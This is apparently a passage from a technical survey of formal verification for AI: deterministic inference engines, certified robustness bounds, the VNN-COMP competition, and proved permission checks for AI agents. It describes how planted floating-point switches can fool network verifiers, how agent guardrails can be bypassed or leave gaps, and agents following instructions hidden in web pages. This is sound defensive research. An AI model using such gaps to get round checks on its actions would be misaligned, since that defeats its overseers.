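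- **Batch:** the same prompt alone and together with others.
- **Chunks:** a prompt processed whole and in pieces of 64 to 1,024 tokens.
- **Prefill and decode:** the logits from when the server wrote an answer, and those from when a second copy of the server read the same text as a prompt.
- **Reuse:** a prompt with and without cached keys and values for its beginning.

The table gives the number of identical pairs. FA3 (FlashAttention 3) and Triton are alternative sets of attention kernels.

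| Model and server mode | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Prefill and decode (of 384) | Reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, vLLM default | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| Llama, vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 or Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama, SGLang default | 156 | 50 | 59 | 4 |
| Llama, SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama, SGLang deterministic, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
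| Gemma, vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma, vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma, SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma, SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

On Gemma, all four of these modes had mismatches in every category. Qin and colleagues traced some of them to the code. Parts of Gemma look back only over a limited window of text, and FA3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether it needs a mask for that window. That choice also affects how the kernel divides its sums, so another user's long text can change the result. SGLang had only 3 matches out of 384 on Llama because its Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decode.

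Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch shows numerical variation, which may not be a bug for the intended use. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* promises only that results don't depend on the size or order of a batch. It describes the feature as beta, and its list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3.

SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* makes a broader claim of "fully deterministic inference". The tests LMSYS published at launch varied the batch and the length of the beginning that prompts shared, but did not compare prefill with decode. Users who send the same prompt would not notice a difference between prefill and decode, because they all get their answers through decode. The difference can matter when the server deletes part of a conversation from the cache and later recomputes it through prefill.

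### The cache invariant

Vosti's proof has two parts. The first covers the engine, the Rust program that schedules requests and manages the cache. Qin and colleagues proved this part in Verus, a program verifier for Rust, by induction over the engine's steps.

The central invariant is that everything in the cache that a request could still read equals what the engine would compute for the same text with an empty cache:

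kv[slot(p)] = f_KV(W, h, p)

Here h is the text so far, p is a position in it, slot(p) is the place in memory where the engine keeps the keys and values for that position, and f_KV is the result of a fresh computation. An empty cache satisfies the invariant trivially. After that, each kind of step must preserve it:

- When the engine reuses part of the cache, it compares the actual tokens. It uses hashes (short codes computed from the text) to find candidates, but two different texts can have the same hash, so a matching hash is not enough.
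- When it computes new keys and values, it writes them to memory that no other request is using.
- When it needs space, it deletes only pages that no active request uses and that no other cached page continues.

From the invariant, Qin and colleagues prove that every output satisfies

logits = Forward(W, h)

where Forward runs the network on the text from an empty cache. The right side contains nothing about other users, chunks or the cache. Two requests with the same prompt therefore get the same first logits. With the same sampler state, they also get the same first token, so their texts are still equal when the engine computes the second one, and so on.

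Real servers have had many bugs that violate such an invariant. In *KVGuard*, Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 29 from the histories of vLLM and SGLang and found eight new ones. In one of the 29, SGLang freed a block of memory that the cache still listed for reuse. Suppose the block held the keys and values for "It is". The next request could overwrite them with those for "I see", and a third request that began with "It is" would then read the wrong ones. The server would not crash, because the block is still valid memory.

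KVGuard checks for these errors while a server runs, by recording which requests may read or write each block and which entries hold current data. With a model of 14 billion weights, each token took 3.0 percent longer on vLLM and 7.4 percent longer on SGLang, but with a very small model the time per token more than tripled at high load. Cheong and colleagues intend it for testing during development. Unlike Vosti's proof, it covers only the runs that testers try, but it works on the servers people already use. Some of the bugs arose when one server passed its cache to another, which Vosti cannot do because it is limited to a single GPU.

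### The proof about the GPU kernels

The engine proof doesn't model any arithmetic. Verus treats each GPU operation K as an unknown function f_K, and assumes only that the result for a request r depends on that request's own input x_r:

K(X)_r = f_K(x_r)

X is the input for the whole batch. This assumption is the contract between the two parts of the proof, and a separate kernel verifier has to establish it for Vosti's kernels.

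For a matrix product, the verifier compares two runs of the same kernel. One multiplies a batch A with many rows by the weights B, and the other multiplies a single row a by the same weights. If row x of A equals a, row x of the first result must equal the second result, bit for bit. The verifier pairs the operations that produce the two results and checks that they occur in the same order. It then traces the results back to the inputs they depend on. The solver Z3 checks, among other things, that the paired loops run for the same number of iterations and that the contract requires all relevant inputs to be equal.

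The proof covers rounding without calculating rounding errors, because both runs perform the same operations on the same numbers in the same order and so round the same way. LARK and Volta, which compare different programs, have to treat numbers as exact.

Attention is harder because prefill and decode do different amounts of work. When prefill processes the 100th token of a long prompt, the kernel may also go through blocks of later tokens, which a mask hides from the 100th, whereas decode has no later tokens to process. The verifier must prove that the extra blocks leave the running totals unchanged to the last bit. Vosti's kernel guarantees this by keeping the old totals whenever a block is completely hidden. In vLLM's Triton kernels, a hidden block can replace a running maximum of minus infinity with zero, which changes later rounding.

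To keep the proof manageable, Vosti chooses its kernels once for each model and GPU. Other engines switch to whichever kernel is fastest for the current load.

### Results and remaining assumptions

Vosti produced identical logits in all 5,488 comparisons, 784 for each of seven Llama and Gemma models. Its fixed kernels reduced its speed somewhat. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both SGLang and vLLM, but it generated tokens at 1.36 to 3.19 times the rate of vLLM's batch-invariant modes and completed simulated agent sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast. It also processed prompts more slowly than SGLang or vLLM, though this mattered little in sessions that spent over 90 percent of their time generating tokens.

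The engine has 14,043 lines of code and 64,952 lines of proof, which Verus checks in 53 seconds on a large server. The kernels need only 500 lines of specification and no handwritten proof. However, the trusted base includes the 17,182-line kernel verifier, Z3, the compiler and the GPU. The link between the two proofs must also be trusted, because no tool checks that the contract Verus assumes is the one the kernel verifier proved.

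The attention proof also assumes that the numbers are finite, which Vosti doesn't check while it runs. Hidden tokens get a weight of zero, but multiplying zero by infinity gives an invalid value, which would make the whole sum invalid.

The theorem doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, such as gpt-oss-20b. In some of these models, each expert can process only a limited number of tokens per batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's even if the arithmetic is exact.

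Most importantly, the proof does not show that the answers are right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zero logits and the same token would be deterministic. An engine that loaded a weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, as a training framework did with gpt-oss-20b, would also be deterministic. Forward describes what Vosti's own code computes from an empty cache, and no theorem connects Forward with the model's definition. UW SyFI Lab's *Ekka* (2026) describes similar silent errors in serving software.

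### Who needs identical answers

In reinforcement learning, a serving engine generates answers and a separate training program recomputes the probability of each token. Rounding differences can make the two programs compute different probabilities for the same model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the team corrected for the mismatch or made the probabilities match exactly.

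The evidence that exact agreement between training and serving improves training is mixed. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a small model reached a higher reward with exact agreement, but training took 2.4 times as long. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reduced the extra time to 25 percent on a larger model and found no meaningful gain in reward, though the run had only 50 steps. Vosti's theorem covers only serving, so the training program would still have to match the serving program.

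**Audits.** An auditor can check that a provider runs the advertised model by repeating a request on a trusted copy. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that one repetition and an exact comparison are enough if inference is deterministic and the auditor has the same software and hardware as the provider. They expect statistical checks to remain necessary because providers use different hardware and software. Their check repeats the request with the same random seed, after which more than 98 percent of tokens match. With about 300 tokens, it can reliably detect that a provider has compressed the weights to 4 bits. An audit can therefore work without determinism, but a small enough deviation could be mistaken for a rounding difference.

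**Reproducing incidents.** In August and September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one of them sometimes gave completely wrong results when choosing the most likely tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, which made the bug hard to find. With deterministic inference, engineers could have reproduced the fault by repeating a reported prompt. Another bug sent requests to servers configured for much longer texts. Vosti's definition would not exclude this bug, because the definition compares only runs with the same configuration.

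## What can be proved about the trained network itself?

Vosti's theorem would hold just as well for a network that labels every photograph "cat". Proofs about the trained network itself concern what it does with its inputs. The most common claim is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input x₀ never change its label:

∀ x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ m(x) > 0

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. The margin m is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Tests can't cover such a claim, because even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10^1,465 images to try.

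### Certified bounds for a tiny network

Suppose a network has two inputs, which should be 1 and 0 but may each be off by 0.1. So x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. The network has two hidden units, and relu again replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂)

m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3

A certified bound is a proved limit on the output over the whole set of inputs. Interval arithmetic gives one with the least computation, by tracking only the smallest and largest possible value at each step. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so m lies between 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1 and 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. These bounds are correct, but they include negative values, so they don't show whether the margin is always positive. The lower bound combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which would require x₁ to be both 0.9 and 1.1.

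Tracking how each value depends on the inputs, as affine forms do, avoids this. Since x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are always positive here, relu leaves them unchanged, and

m = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2x₂

The x₁'s cancel, and m lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The margin is therefore positive for every permitted input.

In deeper networks, the looseness of intervals compounds from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) used intervals for some inner layers to save memory. This moved the bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one, compared with tracking linear expressions throughout.

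### Undecided units

The calculation was easy because no input to relu was negative. Now suppose x₁ lies between 0 and 0.2, and the constant is 0.22 instead of 0.3. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ can then be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. Each unit is undecided, meaning that relu passes the value on for some inputs and returns zero for others.

An exact solver can consider each combination separately, because the network is linear within each one. With n undecided units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking many of them. It solves the linear equations while ignoring relu, then repairs the units whose values violate relu, and splits into cases only when the repairs fail. Its successor, Marabou 2.0, searches for a solution by minimizing the total amount by which the units violate relu.

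Every known verification method takes exponential time in the worst case. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, the Reluplex paper showed that the verification problem is NP-complete by encoding logic puzzles as networks, so a method that was fast for all networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

CROWN and its successors start with an approximation. They enclose relu between two straight lines. For an undecided unit whose input z lies between l and u,

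λz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. Here l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, so the upper line is 0.75z + 0.075. Using the lower line for h₁ and the upper one for h₂ gives

m ≥ λ(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 0.145

The right side can fall to −0.08 with λ = 0 and to −0.03 with λ = 1. The version called α-CROWN adjusts λ automatically for every unit. The best choice here is 0.75, which gives −0.005, still too low to prove that m is positive.

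The verifier therefore splits the problem at the second unit:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and m is at least 0.22.
- Otherwise h₂ equals x₁ + x₂. Since h₁ is at least x₁ − x₂, m is at least 0.22 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.02.

Both cases give a positive margin, so the proof is finished without splitting the first unit. This method is called branch and bound. A verifier that keeps splitting until it has settled every case is complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. One that only computes bounds may return "unknown".

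Each split can double the number of cases, so the amount of computation depends mainly on how many undecided units the approximation cannot handle. Larger changes to the input usually leave more units undecided. The way a network is written also matters. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same claim harder to prove.

### The 2026 competition

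Teams compare their verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 tasks. For each one, a verifier had to prove a claim about a network or find a counterexample before time ran out.

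The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 with no recorded wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8.

| Networks | Weights in each | Tasks | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
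| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu tasks. When researchers first tried these tasks, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

The tasks for VGG-16, the largest network, ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input numbers. The transformers have about 1/1,800 as many weights, but their tasks were harder, partly because attention is harder than relu to enclose between straight lines. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the team that proposed the transformer tasks had removed those that a simple method could prove.

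Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks and received full points. Nobody knows the right answer to most competition tasks, so the organizers reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Other tools were unlikely to find one in this set, because the proposers had also removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks, so some of its 200 proofs may be wrong too.

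Wrong answers are common enough to matter. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Verifiers earn 10 points for a right answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Developers trained one of the competition's image classifiers to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. It labels 57 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35 percent. Ordinary classifiers label more than 95 percent of these images correctly. Each certificate covers only small changes to one image, so every new image needs its own proof.

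### Language models

Words don't change by small amounts, so proofs about language models usually concern the embedding, the list of numbers the model turns each token into. One set of competition tasks uses sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, including one that detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the researchers generated paraphrases, computed their embeddings, and drew the smallest box around them. Each task is to prove or refute that every point in the box gets the same label. Two verifiers settled all 1,080 tasks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs don't cover the much larger language model that computes the embeddings, and a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces.

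*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Earlier researchers had found two attention heads in its first layer that attend to a previous mention of the same name. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head's main target stays the same when every number in the embeddings changes by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. With changes of up to 0.002, they could not prove it for either head. By their calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantees don't extend to replacing even one word.

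The same paper reports certificates for deeper layers and for GPT-2's next token. These are weaker because they depend on an error term estimated from samples and then doubled as a safety margin. A search for counterexamples found none in 450 trials, 150 of them on GPT-2.

*BlockCert* (2025) combines proof and measurement in a similar way for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Suppose each block of the model has a simpler replacement whose output differs by at most εᵢ, and block i magnifies differences in its input by at most Lᵢ. The total difference at the output is then at most

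Σᵢ εᵢ · ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ Lⱼ

Lean checks a theorem of this kind, but the values of εᵢ are measured on a set of prompts, so *BlockCert* makes no claim about all possible inputs. DeepSeek-V3, for which TrainVerify checked a training plan, has more than 5,000 times as many weights as GPT-2 small.

### How rounding defeats certificates

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so rounding can break their guarantees, as Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). Rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only if the margin is close to zero. The margin in the example above is at least 0.02, so ordinary rounding would make no difference.

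*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that someone who chooses the weights can make the difference as large as they like. The method is to add a unit that calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The rest of the network can use the result as a switch. The paper's classifier for handwritten digits was right 98.11 percent of the time at one precision and 0.11 percent at the other.

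Other switches depend on the order of additions. If a unit adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a suitably large number, the result is 512. If it starts with the large number, each 1 is lost to rounding as it is added, and the result is 0. A verifier that follows the first order can account for every rounding error and still compute an interval that excludes 0.

Batch size can also trigger such a switch. On the same GPU, one of the planted networks was right on 0.11 percent of images when it processed them one at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed them ten at a time.

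Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, all of which detected the network that reacted to batch size, because even simple intervals happened to include the dangerous value. They all missed the switch based on precision and the switch with 512 ones, although the switch with 512 ones never activated in the eight environments tried. Someone has to plant these switches, so they are mainly a risk for people who verify a network from a supplier they don't trust.

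A remedy would require giving the verifier the precision and the order of additions used on the machine that runs the network. If both are fixed, bounds that follow the same order also hold for the rounded results. Vosti fixes the order for some language models, but those models are far too large for current verifiers.

The competition has to deal with rounding too. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples that broke a claim only within a small tolerance, so the rules could count both one tool's proof of a claim and another tool's refutation of it as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample that needs the tolerance still earns points but no longer counts against another tool's proof.

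### Proofs for a separate checker

A verifier can also give its reasons in a form that a much simpler program can check. For the second case in the example above, suppose that m were zero or less. Then

0.22 − 2x₂ ≤ 0

Adding twice the known limit x₂ ≤ 0.1 gives 0.22 ≤ 0.2, which is false. The certificate only has to record the split, the multiplier 2 for this case, and similar numbers for the other case. A checker adds up the inequalities and confirms the contradiction, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers. For a large network, the certificate may have to cover thousands of cases.

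George and colleagues' TorchLean lets Lean check some certificates from outside verifiers in this way. In *Formalizing Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2025) define networks and prove properties of them in Isabelle, but only for small examples, such as a network that classifies lines on a tiny grid. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

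Such a requirement would let people check ACT's 200 proofs directly, but it would not by itself stop the attacks by Szász and colleagues. If the checker also assumes exact arithmetic, it will correctly confirm a theorem about a network that behaves differently from the one in use.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Robustness proofs don't establish how often a network is right overall. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on accuracy over all inputs for very small transformers. Its main example is a one-layer model with one attention head that receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest.

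Each of their proofs consists of a program C, which takes the model's weights M and returns a number, and a theorem that holds for all weights:

∀ M: C(M) ≤ accuracy(M)

Once the theorem is proved, running the program C on a particular model's weights gives a guaranteed minimum for that model's accuracy. The length of the proof is essentially the amount of computation C needs.

C could try all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and return the exact accuracy. Each additional number in the input would multiply the work by 64, so this is infeasible for a real language model. C could instead return 0 for every model, which would make the proof very short but worthless.

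Shorter proofs that still establish something useful rely on an explanation of how the model works. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the model outputs the number with the most weight. Because attention takes a weighted average, the worst case for a given largest number occurs when the others are all equally distracting. The program therefore has to check at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of the largest number, one distracting number and the number in the last position, from which the model computes its attention.

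An even shorter proof replaces the table of attention scores with a simple rule that the score rises with the number, plus a limit on how far the real scores depart from that rule. The program has less to calculate, but it must assume that the departures always do as much harm as possible, so the guaranteed accuracy falls.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but more faithful explanations of the model gave stronger ones. The method can therefore also test an explanation, because leaving out something important weakens the guarantee.

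The main obstacle is the error that the explanation leaves as noise. If a model has a hundred unexplained errors of up to 0.01 each, they will typically partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. Unless the explanation shows why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. These worst-case allowances add up through the model and can make the guarantee useless.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying all inputs and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers were not good enough to yield a useful guarantee.

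For language models, the available explanations are much less exact. Researchers often train a simpler stand-in for part of a model, in which only a few "features" are active at a time and each has a readable label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verifiers to limit how far such stand-ins can depart from GPT-2 when synonyms replace the words of a sentence. For a stand-in T that imitates a part P of the model, they look for the smallest δ they can prove such that

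∀ h ∈ H: ‖P(h) − T(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

where H is a set of inputs to that part. The verifier treats P and T as a single network whose output is their difference.

The limit was fairly small in GPT-2's first layers but grew in later ones. Attacks found real differences that also grew, so weaknesses in the verifier don't fully explain the increase. Retraining one stand-in reduced the proved limit by about 90 percent, but only two or three of that stand-in's 20 strongest features for a sentence provably stayed among the strongest when synonyms replaced the words. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21 percent of cases.

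These limits apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built H separately for each layer because current verifiers cannot carry a set of sentences through all of GPT-2. Their certificates therefore show how closely a stand-in matches one layer, whereas the proofs by Gross and colleagues concern the accuracy of the whole model.

### Properties without a formal definition

"The margin stays above zero" is easy to write down. The ten rules for ACAS Xu are too, because engineers know what collision-avoidance advice should look like. But nobody has a formula for "all photographs of a stop sign". Researchers instead prove that small changes to the pixels of one photograph don't change its label, which gives little assurance about rain, graffiti or an unusual angle. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), most work at the time concerned such claims about images.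 They still account for many of the competition's tasks.

The lack of a definition also affects official approval. Brucker and Stell note that industrial standards for safety and security require a formal specification at their highest level.

One way around the problem is to use a second network to define the concept. In one set of competition tasks, a network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the claim is that the classifier labels all of them correctly. The theorem covers everything the second network generates, including any images that don't look like handwriting, but it doesn't cover real handwriting that the network never generates.

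"Is honest" has no accepted formal definition. Defining it as asserting only what the model believes is better than requiring every statement to be true, because an honest speaker can be mistaken and a dishonest one can mislead with true statements. To turn this definition into a theorem, someone would have to specify which of the model's outputs count as assertions and which of its internal numbers constitute a belief. The features in stand-ins are one candidate for representing beliefs, but they are not yet reliable enough. In an example from Ladner and Altho​ff, when synonyms replaced words in a request about growing a pathogen, the request's strongest features became ones about workplace culture.

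Researchers could also train a second network on examples to classify text as honest or dishonest, then try to prove that a language model never writes anything the second network would reject. But the theorem could hold even if the model wrote lies, as long as the second network accepted them. A later section covers the wider dispute over whether AI safety can rest on such definitions.

Some small parts of honesty are easier to specify. For example, "the agent never reports that a test passed when the log records a failure" needs no definition of belief, because a program can compare the report with the log.

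## What can be proved about an agent's permissions?

A language model produces only text, so it needs ordinary software to pay a hotel or delete a file. The software finds a request in the text, such as "pay request 7", and carries it out. Engineers call such a request a tool call. Several teams prove properties of this software without proving anything about the model. Like the proof about hotel payments, their theorems also hold for a malicious agent, such as one that follows instructions hidden in a web page.

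A guarantee of this kind needs two theorems. A no-bypass theorem shows that the software never acts unless a check has allowed the action. An enforcement theorem shows that the check allows only what the policy permits. The payment proof was an enforcement theorem that assumed there was no bypass.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, prove an enforcement theorem for a program that checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean. The policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the program decides as follows:

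allow(c) ⟺ (some permit holds in c) ∧ (every requirement holds in c) ∧ (no prohibition holds in c) ∧ (evaluating the rules caused no error)

The context c contains the proposed call, facts from the company's database and the history of earlier calls. A requirement can therefore refer to past events, such as the customer confirming this exact exchange. The facts never come from the agent, so a note in a document saying that the customer has already agreed doesn't count. Without the last condition, "the order has not shipped" might pass as true because the shipping record is missing.

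Lean checks that the program's decision matches a separate temporal-logic definition of the policy language, for every policy and every history. To apply this result to a real agent, Sankar and colleagues assume that the facts are accurate and every consequential call goes through the program. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) also uses Lean for the formal rules and assumes that the deployed software intercepts every action.

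### Workflows that never end

In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) tries to prove that there is no bypass. The proofs are written in Rocq and cover Mashin, a system that runs AI workflows. In the formal model, a workflow can compute and emit directives, which are requests for something to happen outside the workflow. There are 14 kinds of directive, such as querying a language model, sending a web request or starting another workflow. Workflows in the model have no instruction for acting on the world directly.

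An interpreter carries out the directives. For each one, it first runs four checks, including one of the workflow's trust level and one of its permissions. If all four succeed, it performs the directive and then goes through three more stages, one of which records what happened. If a check fails, the interpreter enters an endless loop that does nothing.

The permission check uses a function that maps each kind of directive to the capability it needs. This is either one of eight capabilities, such as web access, or none, as with directives that only write to a log. A case-by-case proof confirms that the function covers all 14 kinds.

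Workflows can run forever, so induction on the length of a finished run would not cover them. McCann uses coinduction instead, which shows that the next event is acceptable and that the same claim then holds for everything after it. The definition of "safe" uses a flag that records whether a check has taken place:

- A workflow that has ended is safe.
- A step of pure computation leaves the flag as it is, and the rest must be safe.
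- After a check, the flag is true, and the rest must be safe whatever the check answered.
- An input or output is safe only if the flag is already true, and the rest must be safe too.

The main theorem is

∀ h, t, b: safe(b, interp(G(h), t))

Here t is any workflow, b is the initial value of the flag, h is the code that performs directives, and G(h) is that code with the checks and records added. The proof follows one directive through the checks, the action and the records, then reaches the same claim about the rest of the workflow. It needs a second coinduction inside the first because a single directive can cause an endless series of inputs and outputs. Another short proof shows that an output without any earlier check is unsafe, so not everything satisfies the definition.

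However, an interpreter that received a refusal and then performed every directive anyway would still count as safe, because the flag becomes true after any check, even one that ends in a refusal, and never becomes false again. Mashin's interpreter is defined to stop after a refusal. A separate theorem, about a more detailed specification of the interpreter, states that a refused directive causes no input or output. The protection against bypass comes mostly from these two facts and from the restriction on what workflows can express.

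McCann also proves that the result covers workflows that start other workflows, and that workflows can still express any computation. The full development has 454 theorems in about 12,000 lines.

The software that runs Mashin is written mainly in Elixir, not Rocq. To connect the two, McCann rewrote the specification as a 148-line reference interpreter in Elixir and used differential testing, as Amazon does for Cedar. The 188th random input revealed a bug. The interpreter requested a capability named `compute.exec`, but the list of capabilities contained only `compute.code.execute`, so the system refused a command that the specification allowed. After the fix, more than 70,000 inputs produced no disagreement. The paper's main text says these tests compared the reference interpreter with the deployed software, but its limitations section says they didn't test the deployed software directly.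 The trusted base also includes the assumption that the real system has no effects outside the directives.

### Checking a proof for every change

Gopinath proposed in November 2026 that software should check proofs while a system of agents is running. When an agent proposes a change, a copy of Lean checks that it meets that agent's obligations before it takes effect. If a change involves several agents, a coordinating component also checks it against the rules they share.

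The paper's definition of a certificate concerns a machine M, a rule Next for permitted steps and a rule Holds for safe states. A certificate is a set of states, Inv, that satisfies three conditions:

s is a starting state ⟹ s ∈ Inv

s ∈ Inv and M can go from s to t ⟹ Next(s, t) and t ∈ Inv

s ∈ Inv ⟹ Holds(s)

These match `start`, `keep` and `safe` in the payment proof, but also require each step to be permitted. Lean checks a theorem that every run of M obeys both rules exactly when a certificate exists. If a certificate exists, every run obeys the rules, by the same induction as before. Conversely, if every run obeys the rules, the set of all states M can reach is a certificate, although finding a usable description of that set may be hard.

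Gopinath's example of a supervised team shows what such rules still allow. Two agents share a budget of 10, and a supervisor signs only for totals of up to 5. The first agent spends 2, and the supervisor signs and lets the second agent act alone. The second agent then spends 6. The total of 8 is within the budget, so the change goes through, although the supervisor would not have signed for it.

Lean has checked the mathematics, and a small working program applies such checks to one set of components. The network of communicating Lean checkers is still a proposal. Gopinath notes that the theorem about supervised teams doesn't prove that all of a deployed agent's actions pass through the check.

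### A certificate that travels with the action

In these designs, the organisation that runs the agent also runs the check. A bank that receives a payment request from the agent may have no reason to trust the agent or the check. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that the agent attach a short cryptographic proof that its action satisfies an agreed rule.

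The method turns the rule into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. An equation a = b becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose that the agent may pay only payee 7 or payee 9, and only $100. For payee p and amount a, the rule becomes

(p − 7)² · (p − 9)² + (a − 100)² = 0

Both terms are zero or more, so the sum is zero only if both parts of the rule hold. A payment of $100 to payee 8 makes the sum 1, so it fails.

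A certificate has six parts:

Cert = (policyID, action, pub, vk, paramsHash, π)

The first identifies the rule and the version of the compiler that translated it, and the second is the proposed action. Pub is the public data needed for the check, while vk and paramsHash identify the approved key and settings of the proof system. The proof itself is π, and it establishes that

∃w: R(pub, w) = 0

where R is the arithmetic version of the rule for this action and w is data that the agent's side can keep private. A bank might learn that an account covers a payment without learning the balance. It checks π with the approved key and rejects the action if the check fails. It doesn't have to inspect the agent or repeat its calculations.

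Gabbay presents the mathematics but no working compiler and no measurements of how long a proof takes to produce. The certificate doesn't show that the compiler is free of bugs or that the rule was sensible. An ordinary check is simpler when the party carrying out the action has all the data. The cryptography is useful when some data must stay private or the receiver would otherwise have to trust someone else's calculation.

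### Cedar as a limit on agents' tools

Amazon already sells a simpler version of this idea. AgentCore, its service for running agents, has a gateway between the agents and their tools. Since March 2026, customers have been able to attach Cedar rules to this gateway (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Once they do, it blocks every tool call that no rule permits.

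AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes an example rule that allows bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the language model can't change. The quantity and the products come from the model's tool call, and the gateway refuses the call if they fall outside the rule. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always forbid.

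Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so a tool can translate a set of rules into formulas and reason about all possible requests at once. The tool can detect a rule that never applies because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, someone changes the exception for limited-edition products so that it covers only orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 such items would now get the discount, so the tool reports that the policy has become more permissive, even though the longer condition looks stricter.

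For these agents, the proofs about Cedar's Lean model serve as the enforcement theorem, and differential testing tests whether the Rust code behaves like the model. We still have to assume that agents can't bypass the rules, because the rules apply only to tool traffic that customers route through the gateway.

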